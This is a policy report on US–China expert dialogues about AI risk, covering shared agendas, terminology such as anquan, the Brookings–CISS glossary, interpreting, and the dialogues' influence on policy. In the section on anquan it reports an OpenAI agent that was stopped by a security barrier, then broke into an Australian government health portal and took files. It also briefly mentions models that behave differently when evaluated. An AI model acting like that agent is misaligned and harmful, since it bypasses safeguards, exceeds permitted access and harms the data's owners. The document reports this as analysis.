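Chinese and American experts prioritise many of the same subjects. Xiao would begin with misuse by terrorists and criminals, above all cyber attacks and biological weapons. Her proposals include a list of infrastructure that neither side's AI should attack and a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber operations. R. David Edelman of MIT said in the Brookings podcast that Chinese participants had raised the danger of AI being used for bioterrorism. The same dialogue led to a 2026 Brookings report on the risks from non-state actors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

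The proposals for sharing information about incidents are similar enough to combine. In *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), China Daily's account of a Washington event in October, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents of concern, including discussions of public reports. Qi has drafted a possible first message that would give the time of the incident, the sector affected, how sure the sender is about who caused it, any signs of faked evidence, and what the sender has done to contain it. He would use the channel to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real and spreading, and would leave blame for later. Two centres could test this template on a past incident in an afternoon, without using secret information.

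On loss of control, Americans tend to ask for technical detail. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wants the two sides to compare how they contain models during tests, and how they test systems that behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. Xiao also wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly, but she and Sun would discuss jobs, education and the protection of children as well. Sun adds climate forecasting and help for poorer countries. Americans mention these subjects less often, though Xiao thinks they may be the easiest politically. An American centre whose grant covers only catastrophic risks should say so before the agenda is final.

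The deeper disagreement is over who sets the terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan would accept exchanges on incidents and testing methods if they were mutual, but she thinks China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone, as Concordia AI reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She also wants the Global South included, and doesn't want AI security to become an excuse for restricting open models or the movement of researchers. An American draft that starts from American categories of risk may therefore meet resistance even where Cai agrees with its content. It would be safer for each side to write its own list of topics and for the organisers to merge the two.

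KPBS reported that when American AI companies pushed in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow the most advanced AI work, the idea was poorly received in China. Chinese participants already see their country as behind, and could take a slowdown as an attempt to keep it there. James Lewis, an American who has negotiated with China, said at the October event that arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines.

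### The case against taking part

Critics argue that these exchanges lend credibility to Chinese state messaging. In August 2026 the Asia Society held its Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing with the International Department of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The theme was "constructive strategic stability", Xi's phrase for the relationship he wants with the United States. Liu Haixing, who heads the department, urged both countries to reject zero-sum games. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) reported his speech at length and named the Asia Society's co-chair John Thornton among the guests, but included very little about any American's view. The foreign ministry and other ministries commission research from CISS, so its American guests can't assume that it is independent.

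A more specific fear is that exchanges will leak information. Guest and colleagues warn that conversations about safety can spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems, which could leave less time to prepare for them. Guest and Williams add that a participant might reveal something deliberately to win trust. Choosing subjects carefully reduces this risk, but their analysis leaves out espionage, which an agenda does little to prevent.

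Two delegations might also sign the same sentence on testing for chemical risks while one means testing for forbidden text and the other means testing for help to a weapon-maker. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, from a Washington think tank, argues that even a clear agreement would be worthless because nobody could verify it. Inspectors could once count the tonnage of warships, but there is no comparable measure of an AI system's power, so the country that kept its word would be constrained while the other gained an advantage. The article's full title advises Washington to talk but not to sign anything, and its argument is strong against a treaty that nobody can check but much weaker against a workshop.

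Supporters reply that the exchanges never depended on trust. Edelman said the dialogue with CISS rests on "mutual interest", since neither country wants an accident to start a war or terrorists to acquire biological weapons. He compared it with American and Soviet talks during the Cold War. Such an interest can last through a bad year in relations, and the dialogue has continued through one.

The exchanges also teach each side about the other. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in an economic dialogue for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told KPBS that the talks give participants a kind of road map of the other side's views and likely reactions. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a similar argument from Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing. She said that talking shows Americans where China is going,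 where it has failed and where it is vulnerable, and that they could exploit those vulnerabilities. Chu was speaking about dialogue with Chinese officials. Her argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but a Chinese security official could quote it as a reason to keep scholars at home.

On balance, there is a good case for closed meetings on specific topics, because they give state media little to use and an honest record of them can show where the two sides differ. The case for large events with speeches is weaker, because guests learn little they could not have read.

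### What people hold back

Chinese participants have legal reasons for caution, including secrecy laws and the reports they must write for their employers. It is hard to measure how much they leave unsaid, but their published work gives some indication. In her essay for the CISS report of June 2026, Xiao asked Washington for "a shift in mindset" and made no matching criticism of Beijing. In September she mildly criticised Beijing for not publicly stating a clear agenda for the official talks, which left the Americans to propose many of the items. She did not criticise its domestic AI policy, but that may be because she agrees with it rather than out of caution.

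Closed meetings offer better evidence. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has joined Track 2 talks on military AI, told KPBS that Chinese participants had begun to admit that China was behind the United States in some areas, and to say that AI was too important not to discuss. Few Chinese scholars would publish that admission, which suggests that they censor themselves less in private, at least on the technology itself.

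Americans choose their words too, and since 2025 researchers who need the administration's support have had good reason to say "security" where they used to say "safety". Contact with Chinese experts can also be risky. Guest and colleagues warned in 2023 that outsiders might see participants as dealing improperly with an adversary, and that officials might take their talks for unauthorised diplomacy. In May 2024 an opinion column in Weekly Voice called AI company staff who had met Chinese experts "irresponsible" and praised companies that had stayed away. One column is weak evidence that such contact harms careers. But the Treasury Secretary criticised Senator Sanders just for inviting two Chinese scientists to a panel, and a junior researcher has far less protection than a senator.

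Guest and colleagues suggest inviting people from other countries, so that a meeting looks less like a deal between rivals, and keeping some or all participants' names private. Secrecy makes it easier for nervous people to come, but a meeting with no published names is less credible and easier to portray as a conspiracy. Publishing only the names of those who agree is a reasonable compromise. It protects American participants from hostile columnists, but not from a university research office that wants the full list. It helps Chinese scholars less, because their employers already know about the trip.

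## Working in two languages

Once the two sides have an agenda, they have to check that it means the same thing in both languages. The word most likely to cause trouble is *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". English-speaking engineers treat these as separate problems. Xingyu Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, explains in *Not All anquan Is the Same* that safety means stopping a system from harming its surroundings, while security means stopping something in the surroundings from harming the system.

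A single event can be both a safety incident and a security incident. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) ("World Weekly: a 'turning point' for China–US AI?") reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent was collecting medical data when a security barrier stopped it. The agent then found its own way into an Australian government health portal and took internal files. This was a safety failure for OpenAI, because its own system did the harm, and a security breach for Australia. A Chinese speaker can call it an *anquan* incident, which covers both meanings, but an interpreter working into English has to choose between "safety" and "security".

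### One standard, two English titles

In April 2025 China issued a national standard for generative AI services. Its drafters gave it the English title "Basic security requirements". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) instead translated the title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). They explained in a note that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse or sabotage.

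An American would expect the drafters' title to mean rules against hackers, while CSET's title suggests rules against malfunctions. The standard has some of each. Developers must check their models for hidden backdoors and make their answers more accurate. But many of its requirements concern forbidden content. Developers may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", and at least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of 31 listed risks. Violations of "core socialist values" head that list, as China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out.

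China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, thinks the phrase "AI safety and security" in the English version of the Chinese industry's AI safety commitments probably refers first to political security. Its reason is that ten of the 17 companies that signed the commitments also contributed to the standard. This is a fair warning about what Chinese regulators test for, but a weaker guide to what Chinese scientists mean, because people like Andrew Yao use the same Chinese word when they warn that AI could wipe out humanity.

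The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and often only the context shows which is meant. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, which the official English translation rendered as "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, concluded that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public, because the clause follows food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological risks, and the document deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. He could not tell which threats the Party meant. Where the context does not help, he writes "safety/security".

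A translator may need both "safety" and "security" in one document. The English version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, uses "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle, which repeats a familiar official phrase about balancing development and security.

Translation into Chinese can also hide the difference between "safety" and "security". In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to show that it would concentrate on national security and crime. Both names usually have the same Chinese translation, so a Chinese reader could miss the change. American researchers who have replaced "safety" with "security" to suit the current administration have the same problem. The ambiguity can be useful, since an American who has to say "security" and a Chinese scientist who means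 "safety" can accept the same Chinese sentence, though they will still have to agree on an English one.

Xingyu Zhao proposes that Chinese engineers use *anquan* only for safety. For security, they would use *anbao* (安保), a word for protective security such as guarding an embassy. He would leave the names of existing laws and standards unchanged. The proposal will probably spread slowly, if at all, because Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data security already use *anquan*. He also suggests putting the English word in brackets the first time either term appears, which a joint workshop could easily do.

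### How Brookings and CISS built their glossary

Participants in the dialogue between Brookings and CISS found early on that the lack of shared definitions was a "limiting factor" in understanding each other's views, Brookings told an audience in January 2025. At the seventh round they set up a working group on terminology. At its first meeting, held by video, the experts had only a preliminary discussion of the framework and the list of entries. They agreed to keep holding talks and, Tsinghua CISS reported, to give their own explanations of the entries.

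The result is two parallel glossaries. This was sensible, because a single agreed definition of each term would have hidden the differences the experts wanted to understand, and might have taken months to negotiate. Brookings stresses that none of the American definitions is official.

The two sides published the first edition in August 2024. The Chinese half, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has 26 entries. Both halves use the same five groups, which cover weapons, platforms such as unmanned vehicles, technologies such as machine learning, military command, and the relationship between people and machines. The Americans relied heavily on Pentagon documents, and the Chinese on military dictionaries, national standards, textbooks and a paper their government had submitted to the United Nations. The 14-member Chinese working group included two scholars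 from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels, so its half is probably a fair guide to how Chinese officers would read the terms.

At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 more AI risk terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Some of the American definitions are precise. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), a catastrophic risk is one that would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An existential risk would do the same to the whole world. Many researchers use "existential" only for human extinction or something nearly as final, so a Chinese scholar who learned the term from their papers could misunderstand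 an American in this dialogue. The January 2026 update added one term, "loss of control".

When the Chinese experts had no equivalent for an American term, they said so. They noted that scholars developed "meaningful human control" and that it is not an official military term, then gave their own understanding of it, in which people confirm the target and approve the strike. The American entry also comes from two scholars, because the Pentagon's rule instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". For "chain of command", the Chinese offered the nearest term, "command relationship". The Americans defined "decision point" as a place and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The closest Chinese idea was the process by which a commander receives orders, works out what the superior intends and decides what the troops should do.

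The difference between the entries on autonomous weapons matters most. The American definition covers any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Chinese experts quoted their government's division of such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon should have at least five features: it is lethal, operates without any human control, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways people cannot predict. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a country that promised to ban "unacceptable" ones would give up much less than an American might assume.

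The glossary still has large gaps. Neither the American half nor the 2024 Chinese edition defines "safety", "security" or "frontier model", although the China Focus essay praises the definition of "frontier model".

### "Loss of control" in both versions

Li Qiang, a scholar of military law at the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing, wrote the Chinese entry, which the centre published as *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026). Li found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so he started from the ordinary meaning of "control". The table paraphrases both entries.

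| | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | People cannot direct or oversee an AI system | The system does not operate according to the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |
| Causes mentioned | The system's goals are wrong, or it can deceive people, improve itself or copy itself | Mismatched goals, failures in managing resources, or gradual drift in behaviour |
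| Terrorists learning from AI how to make weapons | Not mentioned | Included |

The word "or" makes the Chinese definition much broader. If a trading program misinterprets its instructions and sells the wrong shares until an operator stops it, that is a loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the program was not doing what people intended. It probably is not one under the American definition, because the operator could still stop it. If a chatbot follows a terrorist's request to explain how to make a nerve agent, Americans would call it misuse, but the Chinese entry counts it as a kind of loss of control.

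If the two governments promised to report any "loss of control" to each other, they would be promising different things. The Chinese might report many minor faults and wonder why the Americans reported none.

Li also borrows two tests from international law for when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if, besides paying or equipping the group, it helps to organise or plan the group's military operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li suggests applying both tests to AI by analogy, so a company might have overall control of its agent but not effective control of a break-in that nobody ordered. The American entry does not cover responsibility, which could be one of the first things the two sides argue about after a real incident.

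A small error in the English text of the Chinese entry reverses the meaning of the Chinese. The English reads that terrorists may acquire knowledge of weapons "[w]ithout insufficient management". Tsinghua CISS published the two languages together, so a bilingual reader can spot the mistake, but someone quoting the English in a briefing would repeat it.

### "Super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026 President Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications. After the Washington summit that week, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. On 29 September Trump signed an order requiring the government to use the term. CCTV News reported that he objected to the word "artificial" because it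 means fake.

A foreign ministry spokesperson answered on 26 September that China respected the American choice and that the parties could seek consensus "in light of how the process may evolve", according to the English version in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The Straits Times' report, from AFP, translated the phrase as "in light of the latest situation". Xinhua's wording is about the future of the technology, whereas AFP's could hint at the renaming itself. In neither version did Beijing promise to use the term. CCTV still calls the talks the China–US "artificial intelligence" dialogue, and translates the American term as *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能) when it reports on Trump's order.

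*Chaoji zhineng*, the Chinese translation of the American government's term "super intelligence", already has another meaning. Researchers in both countries use "superintelligence" for a possible AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and *chaoji zhineng* is the title of the Chinese edition of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. If a joint statement said that "super intelligence must remain under human control", the administration would take it to cover today's chatbots, but a Chinese computer scientist might think it covered only future systems. The easiest solution for two research centres is to write "AI" and add a note on the American government's term. A university can still do this because the order on the term applies to the government, though officials may prefer to see their own word.

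Mixing the terms "super intelligence" (SI) and "artificial intelligence" looks awkward. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government broadcaster VOA, refers to "super or artificial intelligence" and calls Hugging Face an "SI platform".

### CICIR's proposal for shared terms

Shortly after the September summit, Liu Chong called for the US and China to develop a common language for AI risks. Liu heads the centre for technology and strategy at CICIR, a state think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. Da Wei of CISS spent most of his career at CICIR. Choi summarises the proposal in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* ("China proposes a common language on risk to the US amid the contest over AI"). The summary is based on a report in the South China Morning Post.

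Liu wants terms and criteria that officials, companies and researchers in both countries can use to answer practical questions, such as how much independent action by an AI is dangerous, which model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. He does not expect the countries to adopt the same industrial policy or share technology. He thinks the technology is changing too fast for fixed red lines, and prefers a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. The IDAIS scientists, by contrast, listed five red lines in Beijing in 2024.

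Liu's proposal also includes the political argument that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of the most advanced American models are closed to outsiders. An American partner could accept the work on terminology without accepting that argument.

Defining an incident will be hard. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The phrase "security incident" may itself be a translator's choice. The Chinese word *anquan*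 covers both safety and security, but Korean, like English, has a separate word for each, so if Liu wrote *anquan*, someone had to choose between them for Korean readers.

Agreeing on terms can also favour one side. Dong Ting of CISS, a member of the Chinese glossary group, argues that the American emphasis on "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley's companies central, both as the source of the danger and as necessary partners in controlling it. She sees similar self-interest in Europe's emphasis on ethics, which builds on its experience of regulating data. By the same reasoning, a Chinese proposal to settle the vocabulary first would give China a say in which risks count.

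### Interpreters

In consecutive interpreting, the speaker pauses every few sentences while the interpreter repeats them in the other language, which roughly doubles the time. If 12 people share a 90-minute session, each can speak for less than four minutes, which is enough for a prepared statement but hardly for an argument. The pauses do give everyone time to notice a strange translation and ask about it.

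Simultaneous interpreters speak while the speaker is still talking, usually from a booth, and the participants listen through headsets. The meeting keeps almost its normal length, but the organisers have to pay for equipment and at least two interpreters, who take turns because the work is exhausting. An interpreter who hears *anquan* has a second or two to choose between "safety" and "security", and listeners who know no Chinese will not realise there was a choice.

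The organisers should send the interpreters the agenda, the slides and a list of agreed terms several days ahead. The Brookings–CISS glossary is a good start for a meeting on military AI. For other documents, CSET's translation lead, Ben Murphy, maintains a free list of Chinese technical terms with English translations (Murphy, in *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*). It also helps if each delegation has one bilingual scholar whose job is to interrupt when a translation is wrong.

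Holding meetings in English is cheaper and faster than using interpreters, and many Chinese scholars in this field speak it well. But they have to argue in a second language against people using their first, and a hesitant answer may sound evasive when the speaker is only looking for a word. The Chinese partner may also choose people for their English and leave at home an official who knows how a rule works in practice.

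### Who reads the originals

Chinese specialists read more American material than American specialists read Chinese material. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, noticed this when he covered a 2025 report by staff of two ministries, an industry alliance and CAICT. The report cites a paper from a German research centre, a list of vulnerabilities from an international security project and Stanford's AI Index. Ding wrote in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that he had learned a lot from the report himself. His newsletter translates Chinese writing on AI for English readers, and he asked for volunteers to help translate the whole report. American knowledge of Chinese AI policy depends heavily on a few people like him.

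Translations can also arrive late. CSET's English version of the final standard on generative AI is dated 28 May 2026, 13 months after China issued the standard and almost seven months after it took effect. Until then, Americans who couldn't read Chinese had only an earlier draft, which had much less detail on training data.

Translators also render the same word differently. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), from a Stanford project, called a CAICT paper on *anquan* an "AI Security White Paper", while Ding translated the same word in the institute's 2025 report as "safety/security". Someone reading only the English might conclude that CAICT had broadened its subject, but at least part of the difference comes from the translation. The English names of organisations can vary too. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) found two websites that gave China's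 safety network the same Chinese name but different English names. Partners should exchange names in Chinese characters as well.

A current AI model can translate a long Chinese regulation into fluent English in minutes, well enough for a reader to decide whether it matters. Its errors are hard to spot because the English reads smoothly. A model may use "security" for *anquan* throughout without mentioning that the word can also mean "safety", or translate a standard Party phrase as though it were a new policy. Asking it to mark every use of *anquan* and explain its choice helps, but a person who reads Chinese should check any sentence that the two sides plan to quote or sign. Unpublished drafts should not go into an online translator unless both sides agree, because the text passes to a company that may be in the other country.

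### Publishing the work

English also has the advantage in publishing. Brookings published its half of the glossary in English. The Chinese experts also published their first half in English, and they published the "loss of control" entry in both languages. They therefore did the extra work of explaining their views to foreign readers. Xingyu Zhao wrote his proposal about Chinese words mainly for Chinese engineers, but added a full English version for international readers and for the archive that hosts it.

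Joint papers on AI governance have mostly appeared on the websites of think tanks and research centres. Publishing there is quicker than in a journal and lets the partners release the English and Chinese versions on the same day. It may help young academics less, because their universities are more likely to count journal articles. The IDAIS scientists issue their statements in both languages. If a joint paper has no Chinese version, most officials in Beijing will know it only from any summary a Chinese participant writes for them.

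## Keeping an exchange going and judging its results

Members of the dialogue between Brookings and CISS have met 14 times since October 2019. They have discussed it publicly often enough to show how an exchange lasts and how hard it is to tell what one achieves.

### How the dialogue began

In July 2019 CISS held a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, Tsinghua's annual security conference in Beijing. According to Xiao Qian in Brookings' webinar transcript *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Brookings then approached Fu Ying about a dialogue on AI and national security. The Berggruen Institute's *8th World Peace Forum* (2019) describes the plan as a project "to limit the weaponization of AI" and names Fu and Ryan Hass as partners. Fu led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired Marine general and then president of Brookings, led the American side.

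Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue at Brookings, told the webinar that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race at the time, but the two countries hardly communicated on the subject. He feared that each would misread what the other was building. He also thought it was better to start with two countries than with the United Nations, because norms on nuclear weapons had begun between the two superpowers and then spread to other countries.

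The teams met in Beijing in October 2019 and in Munich in February 2020, and held the third round online that October because of the pandemic. They kept the talks confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen (2020) reported in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that both teams wanted AI-enabled weapons to obey the laws of war and stay under "appropriate human oversight or control". The teams had also asked whether some targets should be off limits, and whether countries should promise not to corrupt the data used to train weapons to tell soldiers from civilians. The Chinese side proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated.

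The subjects have changed a good deal since then. The table draws on accounts by both institutions, and the dates of the middle rounds are approximate.

| Period | Rounds | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 1–3 | Off-limits targets and data, the laws of war, human oversight of weapons |
| 2021–2023 | 4–8 | Measures to build confidence between the two militaries, scenarios with autonomous weapons, shared terms |
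| 2024 | 9–11 | The glossary, the new official talks, catastrophic risks, disinformation |
| 2025 to February 2026 | 12–14 | Levels of AI risk, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, nuclear and biological security |

The dialogue began with weapons and has moved towards accidents and misuse, where the two countries' interests are closer. This shift has probably helped it to last, but it also left some early questions unsettled. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, admit that the two sides still disagreed about how to distinguish an autonomous weapon from an intelligent one, which matters for any limit on either.

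### How a round runs

Nearly 40 people attended the twelfth round in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after President Trump returned to office. Xiao and Tucker Hamilton, a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force, chaired a session on terms such as "catastrophic risk". Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic chaired another on sorting risks into levels. In the third session, participants worked through a simulation about AI in military command. According to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025), Xue Lan answered questions about China's AI industry over dinner, and Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, was among those who gave closing remarks.

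In the early rounds, before anyone travelled, each side sent the other memos explaining how it understood the subject. Meserole thought the most useful memos were about how AI systems fail. If each country believes the other does not understand the dangers, each has a reason to cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind. From the memos, the Americans learned that their Chinese counterparts knew the risks, and Meserole said this helped the Americans answer people at home who wanted to rush military AI into service.

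Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, introduced scenarios to get people away from what she called their "scripts". The first were short hypothetical cases, some of which already involved nuclear weapons. Later, when the teams could meet in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same side. She wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, so the players had no one to defend. The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider learned a good deal about each team's fears from the scenarios it chose.

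The Chinese delegation includes people from outside CISS. CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) names 17 members, including two retired senior colonels, a specialist in military law and a professor of human–computer interaction. It also mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". At the tenth round, in Bali in June 2024, one of the American moderators worked at the Pentagon's National Defense University. Xiao and Zhu add that both institutions invited official observers. The dialogue is therefore closer to government than the label "Track 2" suggests, which makes its influence harder to judge.

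### What held it together and what held it back

Xiao told the webinar why the talks had continued. Both teams thought the subject was too important to drop, and they believed that scholars could do preparatory work while their governments were not ready to talk. They also had a precedent for agreeing on shared vocabulary in a sensitive military field. In 2022 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms after ten years of difficult discussion.

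Meserole put more weight on how the organisers had set up the dialogue. They agreed at the start to publish nothing for a while, which made the conversation less pressured, and they left time for dinners and private talks. Members had already met twice in person when the pandemic forced the dialogue online, and he thought those meetings helped them a great deal. Xiao and Zhu report that the teams held two rounds a year even when relations were at their lowest.

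The main obstacle to the dialogue was the state of relations between the two countries. Xiao said that it became harder to talk as sanctions multiplied, and that tension between the governments had limited what the experts could achieve. The teams also had few real cases of military AI to discuss, so they had to invent them. Schneider noted that the United States had published policies on military AI while the Americans were still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. The Chinese experts therefore had less to quote when discussing their government's position, and took a greater risk if they described what was not public.

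Hass said in the July 2026 podcast that progress in the talks is "very jagged". At some meetings nothing seems to move, and then the dialogue suddenly becomes more productive. Organisers therefore shouldn't cancel an exchange after one unproductive round, but the same reasoning could excuse any number of them, because the next round might always be the good one. Organisers can avoid this by deciding in advance how many unproductive rounds they will accept before they change the format.

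### What counts as success

Meetings are the easiest thing to count, but even here sources differ. CISS counted 14 rounds by June 2026, while China Focus gave 12 in an essay published the same year. The intervals between rounds are more informative than the total. The teams met about every four months from February 2024 to February 2025, then not again until the Dubai meeting in November 2025, nine months later. The dialogue survived the change of administration but apparently slowed in the first year. It then recovered quickly, with the next round three months after Dubai.

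Whether people stay involved is a better measure, because an exchange depends on what its members remember about each other. Meserole left Brookings to run the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and still took part in the talks. On the Chinese side, Xiao described a pool of nearly 30 experts who contribute even when they cannot attend, and who meet among themselves between rounds. CISS has since used the same team for dialogues with European institutions. When the project began, few Chinese specialists worked on both AI and international security. Its clearest result may be that there is now a group of them who know their American counterparts.

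The publications show what the two sides could agree to say in public. Brookings and CISS have produced parallel glossaries and separate research reports, but no recommendations signed by both delegations. The separate reports do not commit either side to the other's version. The National Committee's digital economy dialogue produced jointly signed recommendations at its eighth round, though the comparison is a little unfair because military AI is a more sensitive subject than trade in digital services.

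The hardest result to measure is whether governments take up ideas from the talks. Funders care about this result most, and participants report on it least reliably.

### Routes into policy

Briefings are the most direct route. Xiao and Zhu say that the two institutions sent summary reports to government departments. Neither has published those reports, so outsiders cannot tell which ideas were in them or whether an official read them. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials* (2025) describes a more visible arrangement. The committee held the fifteenth round of its security dialogue in Guizhou in October 2025 and also met senior Chinese officials, so the Americans could put their points to those officials directly.

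Standards bodies are a possible route for the dialogues' results, but hardly anyone uses them yet. Yaqi Li, in the China Focus essay, proposes that NIST and its Chinese counterpart TC260 each appoint someone to stay in touch with the dialogues. A definition could then enter a technical standard without a diplomatic agreement. The proposal is practical and would cost little, but an American agency would need political permission to make the appointment, and that permission has been missing.

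The third route is for people to move into government and take ideas with them. Li's example is Jade Leung, who went from a research centre in Oxford to become chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute. In the dialogue between Brookings and CISS, the best-known movement has been in the other direction, as Hass, Kahl and R. David Edelman all worked in government before they joined. They know how officials think, but they may also bring their government's existing ideas, which can later look like products of the dialogue.

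In China, ideas from the dialogue may reach the state through other think tanks. Liu Chong of CICIR is on CISS's list of project members and spoke at the Bali round about the official talks. In autumn 2026 he called for a common US–Chinese language on AI risk, a proposal that resembles what the dialogue had been doing for years, though he could have reached the same view without it. Ideas he takes back to CICIR may reach security officials whom CISS does not.

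Edelman pointed out in the podcast that governments have "total deniability" over what a Track 2 meeting produces. This helps officials, who can use an idea without admitting where they got it, but it also means that a dialogue may succeed without leaving any evidence that it did.

### Did the talks prepare the 2024 nuclear understanding?

In January 2025 Kahl told the webinar that both teams had agreed on keeping humans in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and that he was proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle in Lima two months earlier. He did not quite say that the talks had caused the endorsement. Forrest went further, saying that it "came from the publication of a common glossary". He is the funder, and the glossary had been public for less than three months when the presidents met.

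The American commitment to human control of nuclear weapons began outside the dialogue. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, published while Kahl was its under secretary for policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. Human control of nuclear launch was not among the dialogue's points of agreement that Fu and Allen had listed two years earlier, so the principle may well have entered the dialogue from the Pentagon. The US government already accepted the principle, but it is still unclear what changed in Beijing.

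American officials had been trying to persuade Beijing themselves. Before Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quoted an expert who said the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command and control. The White House did not get those limits. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* reports that the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was to continue the conversation with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi. The article suggests that China may have seen little value in a promise the United States had already made on its own, and may have found the offer less appealing because it came from a rival.

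On 5 April 2024 Hass and Kahl claimed in print that both teams shared an understanding on the nuclear point. Their claim is the best evidence for the dialogue, because it appeared seven months before the presidents said something similar. But the interim report that CISS published the next day did not mention it, and neither did Xiao and Zhu three weeks later. Perhaps the Chinese team thought the subject too sensitive to announce before its government had spoken, or perhaps the Americans remembered a firmer agreement than the Chinese did.

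In May 2024 China had still not committed to human control of nuclear weapons, and a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to match the American commitment, as Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms* reported. In September a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding text that included human control of nuclear weapons, which GZERO Media reported under the heading "China's nuclear noncommitment". The Brookings and CISS teams met in Venice on 7 October. CISS (2024) lists sessions on advanced AI, disinformation and future plans, but none on nuclear weapons. Xi agreed to human control of nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November. According to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), this was China's first such statement.

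The wording of the Lima text is the strongest evidence that the dialogue had an influence. The earlier US commitment with Britain and France covered all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, which could include the analysis of warnings. The Lima text, in the White House version that ThePrint reproduced, covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". In April, Hass and Kahl had described the experts' understanding in similarly narrow terms, as human control over the "final decision". The talks may have helped to find the version that China could accept, but any Chinese negotiator might have insisted on the narrow version, since it leaves room for AI in early warning and communications.

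Other channels may deserve the credit for the understanding. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) treats it as the main result of the official talks that began in Geneva. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand in May 2024 as part of another unofficial series. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, rejects the idea that the statement was easy to achieve, as one would expect from the official who had spent a year on it. Each account comes from people close to the channel it favours.

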